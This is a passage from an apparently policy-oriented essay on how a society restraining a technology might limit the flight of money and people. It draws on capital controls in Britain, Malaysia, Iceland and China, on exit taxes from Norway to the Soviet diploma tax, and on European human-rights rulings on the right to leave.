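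Italy's 2004 law on assisted reproduction banned donated eggs and sperm and restricted the number of embryos a clinic could create. A referendum to repeal parts of it failed in 2005, when only about a quarter of voters took part. Many couples went to Spain, but others sued, and from 2009 onwards the Constitutional Court struck down one restriction after another. It takes only a few determined people to bring a lawsuit, so a ban that is vulnerable in court gains little when most of its opponents go abroad.

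Travel for treatment can become an argument for repealing a ban. An ESHRE task force recommended in 2008 that countries loosen their rules so that fewer patients would have to go abroad, according to *Attitudes toward Regulations of Reproductive Care in the European Union*. Doctors at home also have to care for patients whose treatment abroad they could not supervise.

On balance, the evidence suggests that travel prolongs a ban but does not make it permanent. Travel also makes the ban less effective.

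### When the aim reaches beyond the border

Open travel did no harm to Irish voters' aim if they only wanted no abortions in Irish hospitals, but if they believed that each abortion killed a child, an abortion in London was just as wrong. The High Court took that second belief seriously. In 1992 a majority chose to keep the ban and allow travel, which suggests that many of them either held the milder view or could not bear to enforce the stricter one.

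Ireland, Germany and Italy are good evidence that a country can restrict a technology at home and keep its borders open. They are weaker evidence that a society could afford to give up a major technology, because a ban on egg donation costs an economy almost nothing, creates no wage gap that could grow each year, and leads almost nobody to emigrate permanently.

We can learn little about worldwide restraint from these cases. Pedersen's move to Britain did not interfere with Bush's aim of keeping federal money away from the destruction of further embryos. If Bush had wanted to stop the research everywhere, the move would have been a defeat. Patients also weaken worldwide restraint, on a smaller scale, when they pay for treatment abroad. The fees that German couples pay in Spain help clinics there grow and improve a technique that Germany forbids.

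An obligation like Italy's might deter some of those couples, but it would have little effect on a scientist if another country had offered them a laboratory and a passport.

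## Capital controls in Britain, Malaysia, Iceland and China

People can move their money out of a country while staying there themselves. If a country renounces a technology, a family there can keep its house and jobs and move its savings into foreign companies that use the technology. Governments have often restricted such transfers for other reasons, and some democracies did so for years while letting their citizens emigrate.

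### Why governments hold capital in

Economists explain many capital controls with the trilemma, the rule that a country cannot fix its exchange rate, let capital move freely and set its own interest rates all at once.

Suppose a country fixes its currency to the dollar while American savings accounts pay 5%. Its central bank sets its interest rate at 2% to help businesses through a recession. Someone with $100,000 in savings can earn $3,000 more a year by moving it to the United States, with no currency risk as long as the fixed exchange rate holds. Savers therefore sell the home currency for dollars, and the central bank has to supply those dollars from its reserves. If it has $60 billion and loses $5 billion a month, it runs out in a year. Before then it must raise its interest rate to about 5%, let the currency fall, or stop people from moving their money.

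A society practising technological restraint would face this choice for longer than a recession. If its investments returned 5% a year and investments abroad returned 7%, it would lose its reserves under a fixed exchange rate, as in the example. A floating rate would limit the outflow, because anyone who sells the home currency needs a buyer, usually a foreigner who wants to invest in the country or buy its exports. As the currency falls, exports become cheaper, and the country ends up with a trade surplus that pays for the foreign assets.

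Residents who own foreign assets also receive the income from them. Moving $10 billion from a 5% return to a 7% return brings in $700 million a year instead of $500 million, and the government can tax that income if the owners stay. A society that wanted restraint only at home could therefore live partly on the profits of the technology it had renounced, though some citizens would find that hypocritical. Its workers might still lose, because lower investment at home tends to hold wages down. A floating currency would also not prevent transfer, which matters if the society wants restraint worldwide.

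### Britain, 1939 to 1979

Britain introduced exchange control at the start of the Second World War and kept it for 40 years, under Labour and Conservative governments. Its main purpose, according to the Bank of England's *The U.K. exchange control*, was to conserve and increase the country's gold and foreign currency. During the war, residents had to sell their gold and the most useful foreign currencies to the Treasury. Until 1972 they could move money freely within the sterling area, a group of mostly Commonwealth countries that traded and held reserves in pounds, but they needed permission to invest outside it.

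The rules applied to holidays too. From November 1945 an adult could spend £100 a year on private travel abroad. The government withdrew the allowance completely for several months in 1947–48, cut it to £25 in 1952, lifted the limit in 1959 and imposed a new one in 1966. Business Traveller's *Getting a fairer exchange* describes how executives coped with a £50 limit. Colleagues in Brussels or Hamburg paid for their evenings out, and the executives did the same when those colleagues came to London.

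Emigrants faced limits on what they could take with them. The amounts in the table come from the Bank of England and Hansard (1949, 1974, 1978), the official record of Parliament.

| Rule in force from | What a family could take outside the sterling area |
|---|---|
| 1945 | £5,000, in instalments over four years |
| 1948 | £1,000, in four yearly instalments of £250 |
| 1950 | £5,000 to Europe, less to North America until about 1960 |
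| July 1974 | £5,000, or £20,000 if one spouse had reached 60 (women) or 65 (men) |
| October 1977 | £40,000 |
| January 1978 | £80,000 to the European Economic Community, £40,000 elsewhere |

In the 1970s Britain restricted part of an emigrant's savings for four years. Figures in Hansard (1978) add up to about 35,000 emigrants in 1975, with £120 million of their money restricted. That is about £3,400 each, or roughly a year's average pay.

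British residents who wanted foreign shares usually had to buy the currency from other residents. Because this supply was limited, the currency cost more than the official rate. The premium was 43% at the end of 1978, according to the Bank of England's *The effects of exchange control abolition on capital flows*, so American shares worth £100 cost a British buyer £143. If the shares paid 7% a year, the buyer earned £7 on £143, or 4.9%, slightly less than from a 5% investment at home. A society that restrained technology could discourage investment abroad in the same way. But if the gap between foreign and domestic returns kept growing, the premium would have to grow too, which would increase the reward for evading the rules.

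British residents found many ways around the controls. Some bought foreign securities through free markets in Kuwait and Hong Kong, which were inside the sterling area. Importers paid foreign suppliers unusually early, until the government banned most advance payments in July 1965. The controls also depended on neighbouring governments. When Geoffrey Howe, the Conservative chancellor, abolished them in 1979, he wrote to thank the Irish authorities for years of help in making them effective. Even with that help, the controls could not protect the pound. Governments devalued it in 1949 and 1967, and it fell sharply again in 1976.

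Howe told Parliament in October 1979 that abolishing exchange controls would save about £14.5 million a year and the work of 775 staff (Hansard, 1979). He argued that a country with temporary oil revenues should buy foreign assets that would keep producing income. His Labour predecessor, Denis Healey, called the decision reckless and asked how much money would go abroad instead of into British industry and government bonds.

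Healey was partly right. Pension funds invested about 7% of their new money abroad in the first nine months of 1979 and an average of 20% over the next year and a half. Most of the increase came from putting less into British government bonds. The controls had given the government a captive group of lenders, which helps explain why governments of both parties kept the controls.

The Bank of England found that British companies' direct investment in foreign factories and subsidiaries hardly changed after Britain abolished its controls, because companies had long been able to pay for it by borrowing abroad. Over the longer run, it also grew more slowly than investment in foreign shares and bonds. *Mr Major's Written Parliamentary Answer on Balance of Payments* (Major, 1989) shows investment in shares and bonds rising from £0.9 billion in 1979 to £12.9 billion a decade later, and direct investment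 rising from £5.9 billion to £19.8 billion. Prices roughly doubled over the decade, and other countries were opening their markets too, so abolition explains only part of either increase.

Britain's capital controls mostly restricted pension savings and did little to stop companies from investing abroad, which is a difficulty for a society with a worldwide aim.

### Malaysia, 1998 to 2001

Malaysia imposed its controls during a panic that began in 1997, when investors pulled money out of much of East Asia. Thailand, South Korea and Indonesia borrowed from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial crisis, and accepted its conditions. Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, did not want to do the same.

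On 1 September 1998, Malaysia's government began requiring foreigners who sold Malaysian securities to keep the proceeds in the country for a year. It also closed the market in Singapore where traders bet against the Malaysian currency, the ringgit, and fixed the exchange rate at 3.80 to the dollar. A Malaysian travelling abroad could take up to 10,000 ringgit, or about $2,600. Foreign companies that had built factories in Malaysia could still send their profits home.

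In February 1999 Malaysia replaced the one-year ban with a levy. Investors paid 30% on money withdrawn within seven months of bringing it into the country, 20% between seven and nine months, 10% between nine and twelve, and nothing after a year. Malaysia taxed only the profits on money brought in after the levy began. It abolished the last of these charges in 2001.

Malaysia's controls stopped the outflow of capital. Kaplan and Rodrik (2002), in *Did the Malaysian Capital Controls Work?*, cite IMF staff who found little evasion. The central bank cut interest rates while keeping the exchange rate fixed, as the trilemma predicts.

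Economists still disagree about whether the controls sped up Malaysia's recovery. In the year after September 1998, South Korea and Thailand did about as well without them, and by some measures better. Kaplan and Rodrik consider that comparison unfair because those two countries had turned to the IMF months earlier and were already past the worst of the crisis. When they compare the first year after each country's emergency measures, they find that Malaysia's economy recovered faster and its workers lost less in jobs and wages. Their estimates cover the whole package of measures, including the lower interest rates that the controls made possible.

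Dornbusch (2002), in *Malaysia's Crisis*, replies that the panic was ending anyway. He points out that Malaysia had started with less short-term foreign debt than its neighbours, and that American interest rate cuts soon calmed markets everywhere. The two sides also disagree about the final weeks before the controls. Kaplan and Rodrik put interest rates on ringgit deposits in Singapore at between 20% and 40% just before September, a sign of heavy speculation. Dornbusch reports that the rates fell to about 10% in August and jumped to 28% on the day the controls began, which suggests that the controls caused the last spike.

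Other researchers found smaller effects. Tamirisa, Johnson and Kochhar, in *Malaysian Capital Controls Macroeconomics and Institutions*, conclude that the controls neither helped nor harmed the economy much. According to *Malaysian Capital Controls*, most of the money that was going to leave had done so before the controls began, so they mainly insured the country against another shock. *How Effective are Capital Controls?*, which uses data from 1990 to 2010, finds that well-targeted controls can slow short-term flows without driving away foreign companies, at least for a few years.

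Malaysia's controls also favoured businesses close to the government. *Cronyism and Capital Controls* (Johnson and Mitton, 2003) estimates that companies with ties to Mahathir gained $5 billion in market value in September 1998, and that about $1.6 billion (32%) of the gain reflected the higher value of those ties. Mahathir also dismissed his deputy and rival, Anwar Ibrahim, almost as soon as the controls began, which may explain part of the increase. But any permit system gives officials favours to hand out. With Britain's 43% premium, permission to buy £1 million of foreign currency at the official rate was worth £430,000. A restraining society that let some companies invest abroad would have to guard against the same corruption.

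Controls can also move a market out of a government's reach. In a comment printed with Kaplan and Rodrik's paper, the economist Liliana Rojas-Suarez argued that Malaysia's earlier limits on money coming in had led traders to move to Singapore. The market they built there, she said, later allowed speculators to bet against the ringgit on a large scale.

Malaysia's experience is mostly relevant to short emergencies. Dornbusch expected unannounced, temporary controls to halt a panic, but thought lasting ones would waste capital by keeping it in poor investments. Investors who flee a panic may want to return when it ends, and Malaysia could sell bonds abroad again by May 1999. Investors who leave because a ban has lowered their profits have no such reason to return while the ban lasts.

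### Iceland, 2008 to 2017

Iceland let its currency, the króna, float before its crisis, so the simple version of the trilemma does not explain why it needed controls. In October 2008 its three largest banks, whose assets were several times larger than the national economy, collapsed within days. Foreigners held króna investments worth a large share of national income and wanted to sell them. Many companies and some households had borrowed in foreign currencies, and most mortgages rose with inflation, so each further fall in the króna threatened to bankrupt more borrowers. A floating exchange rate limits an outflow, but the currency may first fall further than the country can bear.

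Iceland's government imposed controls in November 2008 as part of an IMF rescue. Foreigners could collect interest on króna bonds but could not convert the bonds themselves into foreign currency. Exporters had to bring their foreign earnings home. Residents could not buy foreign shares, and larger transfers of savings needed an exemption from the central bank. Travellers who showed a ticket could buy a limited amount of foreign currency each month. For years the limit was about 350,000 krónur, or roughly $2,800.

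Iceland's government called the controls temporary but kept extending them, partly because the trapped money would have left quickly if it had lifted them. Krónur were cheaper abroad, so anyone who could buy them there and spend them in Iceland made a profit. The authorities kept rewriting the rules to prevent this. Pension funds couldn't put new savings abroad, so they bought up much of the Icelandic stock market instead.

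In 2015 the government offered the failed banks' creditors a choice between surrendering part of their Icelandic assets and paying a 39% tax. They surrendered assets worth about a sixth of a year's national income. This removed the threat to the króna, and tourists were bringing in foreign currency, so the government lifted nearly all the controls in March 2017, more than eight years after imposing them.

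People could still leave Iceland while its capital controls were in force. Icelanders may live and work anywhere in the European Economic Area, and many went to Norway. In 2009 nearly 5,000 more people left Iceland than arrived, about 1.5% of the population, although around half of that net loss were foreign workers. East Germany's net loss in 1953 was only slightly larger as a share of its population. Iceland did not respond by restricting travel, and from 2013 more people arrived than left. Iceland could recover from its financial crash, however, while the disadvantage of a society that restrains technology might never go away.

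### China's personal quota

China has controlled capital for much longer than Malaysia or Iceland did. Since 2007 each citizen has been able to exchange yuan for up to $50,000 of foreign currency a year without special approval. Most people earn far less than that, so the quota mainly restricts the wealthy. Someone who sold a Beijing flat for $1 million would need 20 years to move the proceeds abroad using only their own quota. Emigrants can apply to transfer more, in stages, under separate rules from 2004.

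In August 2015 China's central bank let the yuan fall by almost 2% in one day, and many people expected a larger fall. The bank spent heavily to slow the decline. China's foreign reserves fell from close to $4 trillion in mid-2014 to just below $3 trillion in January 2017.

The government left the quota unchanged but enforced it more strictly. It restricted the use of Chinese bank cards to buy insurance policies in Hong Kong, which many people had used as a way to invest abroad. From January 2017, anyone buying foreign currency had to state what it was for and promise not to spend it on foreign property or securities. Officials examined large company transfers more closely and discouraged purchases of hotels, film studios and football clubs. (A later section covers China's approval rules for foreign investment in AI companies.)

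The pressure eased during 2017. Reserves recovered to about $3.1 trillion, and Chinese companies' direct investment abroad fell by more than a quarter. The rules were not the only cause, since a weaker dollar also helped.

China's government had great power over its banks but could not close every route for moving money abroad. Families pooled the quotas of relatives and friends, a practice that Chinese people compare to ants moving house. Companies overstated the price of imports to send extra money to partners abroad. In 2015 and 2016, China's balance of payments contained unexplained outflows of roughly $200 billion a year, much of which was probably capital leaving without permission. Controls therefore slow an outflow best when the owners of capital have little experience of evading them. A restraining society would have to maintain its controls for decades, while accountants and banks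 kept learning how to get around them.

### What the IMF recommends

The IMF's founding agreement allows members to control movements of capital, but they need the Fund's approval to restrict ordinary payments such as those for imports or travel. Britain therefore needed a waiver when it brought back its limit on holiday money in 1966, but it could restrict emigrants' savings without one.

In the 1990s the IMF strongly favoured free movement of capital. In 2012 it adopted a more cautious position, accepting that controls on inflows can be useful during a surge of foreign money, provided that they do not replace necessary changes in economic policy. It advised countries to control outflows only during a crisis or when one is approaching, and to end the controls once the crisis has passed. In 2022 it also accepted limits on inflows before a surge begins, mainly to keep countries from building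 up dangerous foreign debts. It left its advice on outflows largely unchanged.

Outflow controls also have a worse reputation than inflow controls. Ghosh and Qureshi, two IMF economists, note that outflow controls have more often accompanied autocratic governments, failed policies and financial crises, and argue that this association has hurt the reputation of inflow controls too.

Permanent outflow controls to protect a ban on a technology would go against the IMF's advice. However, the 2022 revision of that advice treats measures taken for national or international security separately, and a government that feared the technology could cite security. European law is a stronger obstacle. Howe noted that abolishing its controls brought Britain into full compliance with its Community obligations, and European Union members today must generally allow capital to move freely. Iceland had a similar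 obligation, but in 2011 a European court accepted its controls because the crisis was so severe.

### Holding money without holding people

A government that restricts capital leaving the country does not inevitably go on to restrict people leaving. Britain controlled capital for 40 years and Iceland for more than eight, and neither stopped its citizens from emigrating. Around 200,000 people a year left Britain in the mid-1970s. France and Italy also kept capital controls until the late 1980s.

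Britain's capital controls could make leaving much harder, because people need money to start a new life. In July 1974 the British government admitted that retired emigrants might find it difficult to settle abroad while their savings were restricted, and it raised their allowance to £20,000. When the limit for families moving to the European Economic Community doubled to £80,000, a columnist in The Spectator (1978) welcomed the change as an "enlargement of the freedom of movement".

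Emigrants could sometimes get their restricted money out early by paying the premium. When the premium was 43%, £10,000 above the allowance bought only as much foreign currency as £7,000 did at the official rate, so the control worked like a 30% tax on the money emigrants took out above the allowance.

The effect of such a charge depends on a person's age and wealth. Suppose an engineer earns $50,000 a year at home and could earn $75,000 abroad. She has $100,000 in savings, all above the allowance, and loses 30% of it by leaving. Her higher salary makes up the $30,000 in a little over a year. A retired couple with $400,000 in savings lose $120,000 and have no salary to replace it. A young specialist with few savings loses almost nothing.

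General capital controls are a poor way to prevent transfer because they restrict retired people more than specialists. They work better on a founder whose wealth is in shares of a domestic company, although she could still emigrate and persuade foreign investors to back a new company.

A government worried about transfer can instead restrict only investment in the technology. Since January 2025 the United States has banned its citizens and companies from some investments in Chinese firms that develop advanced AI, computer chips or quantum computers. Its aim is to slow a rival rather than to renounce these technologies, but a restraining society could use the same method without restricting ordinary savings. The American rule also applies to citizens who live abroad. To escape it they would have to give up their citizenship, which can trigger an exit tax.

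## Taxes on leaving

A government can charge people for leaving in two main ways. Several democracies tax people, when they leave, on how much their property has risen in value. The other way, taxing the income they earn abroad afterwards, is mostly a proposal, which the economist Jagdish Bhagwati made in 1972.

### Taxing gains on departure

Most countries tax a rise in the value of shares only when the owner sells them. Someone who founds a company, builds it up for 20 years and moves abroad before selling may never pay tax at home on the gain. An exit tax prevents this by treating emigrants as if they had sold their property just before leaving.

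The United States taxes people who give up their citizenship and long-term residents who give up permanent residence. Moving abroad does not trigger the tax, because American citizens owe US tax wherever they live. According to the IRS guide *Expatriation On or After June 17, 2008*, people owe it only if they had a high average income tax bill over the previous five years (more than $206,000 a year for those leaving in 2025), are worth at least $2 million, or have failed to certify that they obeyed the tax laws.

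Suppose a founder paid $100,000 for shares that are now worth $10 million. If she left in 2025, the first $890,000 of her $9.9 million gain would be exempt, and she would owe about $2.14 million on the remaining $9.01 million at the top federal rate of 23.8%. If she had sold the shares as a citizen, she would have owed about $2.36 million, so the tax does not penalise her for leaving. But unless the IRS lets her defer payment, she has to find the money without having sold anything. A highly paid engineer who keeps her savings in cash has no gain to tax and can leave almost free of charge.

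Norway tightened its exit tax because rich people were moving to Switzerland, mostly to escape an annual tax on net worth, according to NewsInEnglish.no's *Sharper ‘exit tax’ draws both praise and complaints* (2024). Norway already taxed unrealised gains on shares at 37.84%, but BDO's *Norway National Budget 2025 makes amendments to exit tax rules* explains that the country used to cancel the bill after five years abroad. Owners who waited that long could sell their shares and pay Norway nothing. People who have left since 20 March 2024 must now settle the bill within 12 years. The 2025 budget exempted the first 3 million kroner of gains (roughly $300,000).

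A Norwegian with a gain of 20 million kroner would therefore pay 37.84% of 17 million, or about 6.4 million. Schjødt's *The Norwegian National Budget for 2025* lists three ways to pay: at once, in interest-free instalments over 12 years (about 536,000 kroner a year in this example), or with interest after 12 years. People who move back within that time no longer owe the tax. The government also proposed that emigrants put 70% of any dividends from the shares towards the bill.

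The Norwegian government's *Response to the request for information concerning Norwegian exit tax rules* justifies the tax on the grounds that shareholders can leave profits in a company for years without paying personal tax on them. If they emigrate before taking the money out, Norway loses tax that it had only postponed.

An exit tax can also discourage people from arriving. The law firm Wikborg Rein reports that a Norwegian tax commission raised this concern and recommended exempting temporary residents, as Denmark does. A society that had renounced a technology would have the same problem if it wanted to attract people to replace those who left.

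### Bhagwati's tax on emigrants' income

Bhagwati (1972), in *The brain drain and income taxation*, was concerned with doctors, engineers and academics who left poor countries for rich ones. He proposed that skilled emigrants to the United States pay 15% of their income to their countries of origin indefinitely, and later changed this to 10% for ten years. *Tax Policy in the Presence of Emigration* (Bhagwati and Hamada, 1982) says the money could go to each emigrant's own country or to developing countries as a group.

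The economic case for taxing emigration is rather like the case for taxing pollution. When a doctor leaves, her country loses her future taxes and the training it paid for, and her former neighbours lose some of the benefit of her work. Clemens, an economist who opposes such taxes, explains that in theory a charge equal to this loss leads people to make efficient decisions, even if the victims never receive the money. Those who gain more from leaving than others lose will pay and go, and the rest will stay.

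Suppose a doctor earns $30,000 at home and $150,000 abroad. If her income abroad is taxed at 10% for ten years, she pays $15,000 a year, or $150,000 in total. She still keeps $135,000 a year before other taxes, which is 4.5 times her old salary, so the tax would raise money without giving her much reason to stay. A permanent tax of 15% would do more to delay people close to their threshold for leaving. If incomes abroad pulled ahead by 2% a year, as in the first section, this tax would postpone each departure by about eight years.

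The main practical difficulty is collecting the tax. The doctor's home country can't easily inspect her foreign payslips, so it needs help from the country where she now works, which benefits from her move and may see no reason to tax her twice. The United States can tax its citizens abroad partly because foreign banks report those citizens' accounts to it. Eritrea asks its citizens abroad for 2% of their income and has refused consular services to people who do not pay.

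Even a small tax could raise a lot of money from a large, well-paid diaspora. *Taxation and Skilled Indian Migration to the United States* concludes that a surcharge on the American incomes of Indian citizens could add significantly to India's budget, although the country loses a fairly small share of its skilled people. Dumitru (2012), in *Skilled Migration*, criticises the proposal but describes it as an attempt to reconcile the right to leave with the interests of poor countries. (The next section covers what skilled emigrants may owe.)

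### Germany's flight tax

Germany introduced its Reich Flight Tax in December 1931, when a banking crisis was driving money out of the country. Germany was still a democracy, although Chancellor Heinrich Brüning governed largely by emergency decree. Emigrants with more than 200,000 Reichsmarks or a yearly income above 20,000 had to pay 25% of their assets, not just of their gains. The tax was meant to keep rich people and their money at home, and it had raised less than a million marks by 1933.

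The Nazis kept the tax and used it against the people they were driving out. In May 1934 they lowered the asset threshold to 50,000 marks. Lernen aus der Geschichte, a German history education site, reports that revenue rose to 17 million marks in 1933 and 342 million in 1938, with 90% coming from emigrants persecuted on religious or racial grounds. JTA's *Nazis exacted $70,000,000 flight tax in 4 years* (1937) quotes a German newspaper as openly saying that the tax, meant to deter capital flight, had become a substantial source of revenue.

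Capital controls from the same crisis took most of what was left. Emigrants had to exchange their remaining marks through the state at a worsening rate. By September 1939 they were losing about 96% of the value. A family with 100,000 marks would have paid 25,000 in flight tax and received foreign currency worth about 3,000 marks for the rest.

These charges kept some Jews in Germany, because leaving meant starting again with almost nothing. In late 1938 the regime also began to confiscate the property of Jews who stayed, which removed this reason for staying. The violence of that November gave people a more urgent reason to leave, and emigration rose sharply. In October 1941 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, banned Jewish emigration.

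Brüning's government did not plan any of this, but its successors could extend its tax just by changing the threshold. The Nazis would have robbed Jewish emigrants without this tax, since they invented many other charges. Still, a society that taxes departure to protect a ban has to consider how a worse government might use the same law.

### The Soviet diploma tax

On 3 August 1972, visa offices in the Soviet Union began to display lists of the fees charged to emigrants with university degrees. The Wende Museum's *The Education Tax and the Jackson-Vanik Amendment* puts the fees at 4,500 to 12,000 roubles, depending on the degree. A young engineer or scientist earned 100–120 roubles a month, so the charge came to three to ten years' pay. Under the decree, reprinted in JTA's *Full texts of visa fee laws*, people moving permanently to capitalist countries had to pay it as compensation for the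 cost of higher education. Most of those affected were Jews who wanted to go to Israel.

The stated reason for the Soviet tax resembles Bhagwati's, but emigrants had to pay it before they left, out of their Soviet wages. They could also argue that they had already paid for their education, because the state had kept those wages low.

The tax did little to stop emigration as a whole. A report by the Soviet secret police found that only 13.5% of the roughly 29,000 Jews who left in 1972 had degrees. In response to the tax, Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed denying normal US trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration or charged more than a nominal tax on it. Moscow waived the tax for a handful of applicants, but JTA's *Congressmen react cooly to report of Soviet waivers* reports that members of Congress considered this inadequate. The Soviet government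 stopped collecting the tax in 1973.

Congress passed the Jackson–Vanik amendment anyway, and it became law in January 1975. The Soviet Union then rejected the trade agreement that the amendment affected. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to 13,000 in 1975, then rose to 51,000 in 1979, so it is hard to tell whether the amendment helped people leave. But the amendment shows that a powerful country may treat a tax on leaving as a violation of rights and respond with trade restrictions. Such restrictions could hurt a restraining society that depended on imports.

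### The Swiss vote of November 2025

In Switzerland, the possibility that rich people would leave affected a vote on whether to introduce a tax. The youth wing of the Social Democratic Party proposed a federal tax of 50% on inheritances and gifts above 50 million francs, with the revenue reserved for climate policy. On an estate of 200 million francs, the tax would have been 75 million. The proposal also required the authorities to prevent avoidance, "particularly with regard to" leaving Switzerland, but included no specific measures for doing so.

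The Swiss Federal Council's *Botschaft zur Volksinitiative «Für eine soziale Klimapolitik»* (2024) explains what the government thought this clause could allow. The government ruled out taking away passports or imposing capital controls, because either would interfere disproportionately with personal freedom. It also rejected a 50% exit tax on wealth above 50 million francs, which would be due without a death or gift and could force families to sell businesses in order to move. It thought the law might instead treat emigrants as Swiss residents for a limited period, such as five years, and tax their estates if they died within it. But no other country had agreed to help Switzerland collect inheritance tax.

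Officials would also have had up to three years after the vote to write any measures against leaving, and people could have left before those measures took effect. Norway avoided this problem in 2024 by applying its stricter rules from the day it announced them.

Peter Spuhler, the owner of the train manufacturer Stadler Rail, said the proposal was forcing him to emigrate and that his heirs might owe up to 2 billion francs. Some people reportedly left before the vote. The finance minister of the canton of Nidwalden said that millionaires had left but that she could not be certain why, according to World Radio Switzerland's *Possible new tax could force millionaires out*. On 30 November 2025, 78.3% of voters rejected the tax, and Bloomberg's *Swiss Reject Millionaire Inheritance Tax Fearing Exodus of Rich* (2025) reports that it failed in every canton.

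Fear of an exodus was only one argument against the proposal, so the size of the defeat does not show how much that fear mattered. But the campaign fits Hirschman's observation that the threat of capital flight can block a reform before anyone leaves.

### How many people move because of taxes

Swiss economists tried to estimate whether such threats were credible. In *Bundeserbschaftssteuer gemäss der «Initiative für eine Zukunft»*, a report for the tax authorities, Brülhart (2024) expected Switzerland to lose 49–74% of the people affected and 77–93% of the wealth to be taxed, including people who would decide not to move there. After counting lost income and wealth taxes, he estimated that the net effect on public finances would range from a loss of 700 million francs a year to a gain of 300 million. Foellmi, Keuschnigg and Legge (2025) expected a smaller loss of wealth, about 310 billion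 francs out of 560 billion.

Brülhart's prediction depends on which earlier studies are the best guide. Research on inheritance taxes, mostly in the United States, suggests that raising the rate by 10 percentage points drives away 20–40% of the taxed wealth. But those studies include moves between states or cantons, and several of the results were not statistically significant. Two studies of wealth taxes measured only international moves. Brülhart converted their results to the same scale by treating a 1% annual wealth tax as equivalent to a 26% inheritance tax once every 30 years. On that scale, the loss was about 5% in the Swiss canton of Lucerne and under 1% in Sweden. He relied mainly on the higher figures. A 50% tax is also far larger than any change in these studies.

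In Swissinfo's *Would inheritance taxes trigger a mass exodus of millionaires from Switzerland?*, he called threats to leave over ordinary tax increases "cheap talk" and said that the 50% tax was an exception. After Norway raised its wealth tax in 2022, early reports found that 105 of its 400 richest people lived abroad or had transferred wealth to relatives who did. Revenue from the tax still rose, because the people who stayed paid more.

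The best evidence on skilled workers comes from Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva (2016), who used patent records to follow highly productive inventors between countries. If a country raises its top tax rate from 40% to 46%, these inventors keep 10% less of each extra dollar. By the study's estimates, the country would lose about 10% of the foreign inventors in this group but only 0.3% of those born there. Most people seem to need a much better reason than tax to leave home. A ban on their field might be one, but studies of tax rates can't measure its effect.

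### When a tax amounts to a ban

The American and Norwegian taxes look like fair settlements because they collect what people would have owed if they had stayed and sold their assets. The Swiss government accepted this reasoning when it defended existing taxes on businesses that move assets abroad, since those assets had already risen in value, but it rejected an exit tax on wealth itself.

The timing of a tax on leaving matters as much as its size. Bhagwati's doctor pays $150,000, but out of a salary she earns only because she left. The Soviet engineer had to come up with as much as ten years' wages before earning anything abroad. A tax that people can't pay out of what they own or will earn effectively bans everyone without a rich sponsor from leaving.

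A fair exit tax might recover very little from the people a technological ban affects most. If a country outlaws a company's main product, the company's shares may collapse, wiping out the founder's taxable gain. A researcher's most valuable asset is usually her knowledge, which no exit tax covers. The state could collect a share of her foreign salary under Bhagwati's design, but its revenue would then grow as the technology it had banned became more profitable abroad.

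Revenue from a tax on leaving could make up for drain, for example by paying to train a replacement, but the tax would not stop transfer. A foreign laboratory that wanted a researcher badly enough could pay the tax for her. To prevent the transfer, the government would have to set the tax higher than any employer would pay, and it would then be forbidding her to leave.

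## The right to leave and what may limit it

Most governments have promised to let people leave. Article 13 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1948, gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own, and to return to their own. The Declaration is not a treaty, but Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights makes the right to leave binding on the more than 170 states that have joined it.

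Under Article 12, a state may restrict leaving only by law, and only where necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights and freedoms of others. National prosperity is not one of these grounds, so a government that wanted to hold people because their departure hurt the economy would have to present the loss as a threat to one that is, such as public health. It could defend a restriction meant to prevent transfer more directly, on grounds of national security.

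The most detailed guidance on these rules is the Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 27* (1999). The Committee's independent experts monitor the Covenant, and their interpretations carry weight but do not bind governments. They wrote that the right covers both short trips and permanent emigration, for any purpose, and includes the right to a passport. Restrictions must remain the exception, and each must pass a proportionality test. It must be capable of achieving its purpose, be the least intrusive measure that would do so, and cause harm no greater than the interest it protects can justify.

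For example, the Committee said that stopping someone from leaving merely because they hold state secrets would fail this test. It had objected to a draft clause of that kind in its 1992 *Concluding Observations* on Belarus. It was also concerned about indirect obstacles, such as passport fees far above the cost of issuing the document, compulsory deposits, and the sacking of people who apply to leave.

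### Two Russians who knew secrets

European states that joined a protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights accepted an almost identical right to leave, which the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg enforces. *Bartik v. Russia* (2006) was the court's first ruling on a travel ban based only on a person's knowledge of state secrets.

Arkadiy Bartik began working in 1977 for Raduga, a Russian state agency that designed rockets and space equipment. He signed promises of secrecy in 1977, 1989 and 1994, and the 1989 promise also restricted his foreign travel. He resigned in August 1996. A few months later his father, who lived in Germany, fell ill, and Bartik applied for the passport that Russians need to go abroad. Officials imposed the five-year ban that Russian law allowed for people who had known important state secrets, so he could not get a passport until 2001. By then he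 had been unable to leave the country for 24 years.

The government argued that Bartik had led a team and kept workbooks of top-secret information until days before he resigned, and that the ban was temporary. The judges accepted that the ban had a basis in law and that national security was a legitimate aim. But the government had not explained how keeping him in Russia served that aim. The Soviet state had combined the travel ban with censoring letters and forbidding unsupervised contact with foreigners. By the 1990s Russians could write and speak to foreigners freely, so an engineer who wanted to reveal secrets could do so without leaving the country.

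The judges also objected that the ban applied to every journey, whatever its purpose. Russian officials and courts had asked only whether the information was still secret, not whether a visit to a sick father endangered anyone or whether a milder measure would be enough. The judges unanimously found a violation and awarded Bartik €3,000. By then the ban had expired and he had moved to the United States.

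In the next case, *Soltysyak v. Russia* (2011), Russia tried to persuade the European Court of Human Rights that the facts were different from Bartik's. Sergey Soltysyak was an army officer at the Baikonur launch site who knew the results of secret rocket tests. Unlike Bartik, he had signed a contract accepting a possible travel ban after he left, and the government said he had received a 20% pay rise in return. It also argued that foreign agents or terrorists might get hold of what he knew if he went abroad. The judges dismissed the danger of abduction as "mere conjecture" because officials had never assessed the risk to him in particular. They repeated that he could pass on what he knew without going abroad or meeting anyone, and held that neither his rank nor his contract changed this.

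Russia kept the ban despite these rulings. In *Berkovich and Others v. Russia* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights found the same violation again and asked the Committee of Ministers, which supervises compliance, to identify what Russia had to change. Russia stopped being a party to the Convention in 2022.

The reasoning in *Bartik* is a serious problem for anyone who wants to prevent the transfer of knowledge by restricting travel. Soviet weapons scientists, too, could pass on what they knew without leaving home. To make a travel ban effective, a government would also have to watch its experts' letters, calls and visitors. A society that began with a narrow travel rule might therefore end up restoring much of the Soviet system.

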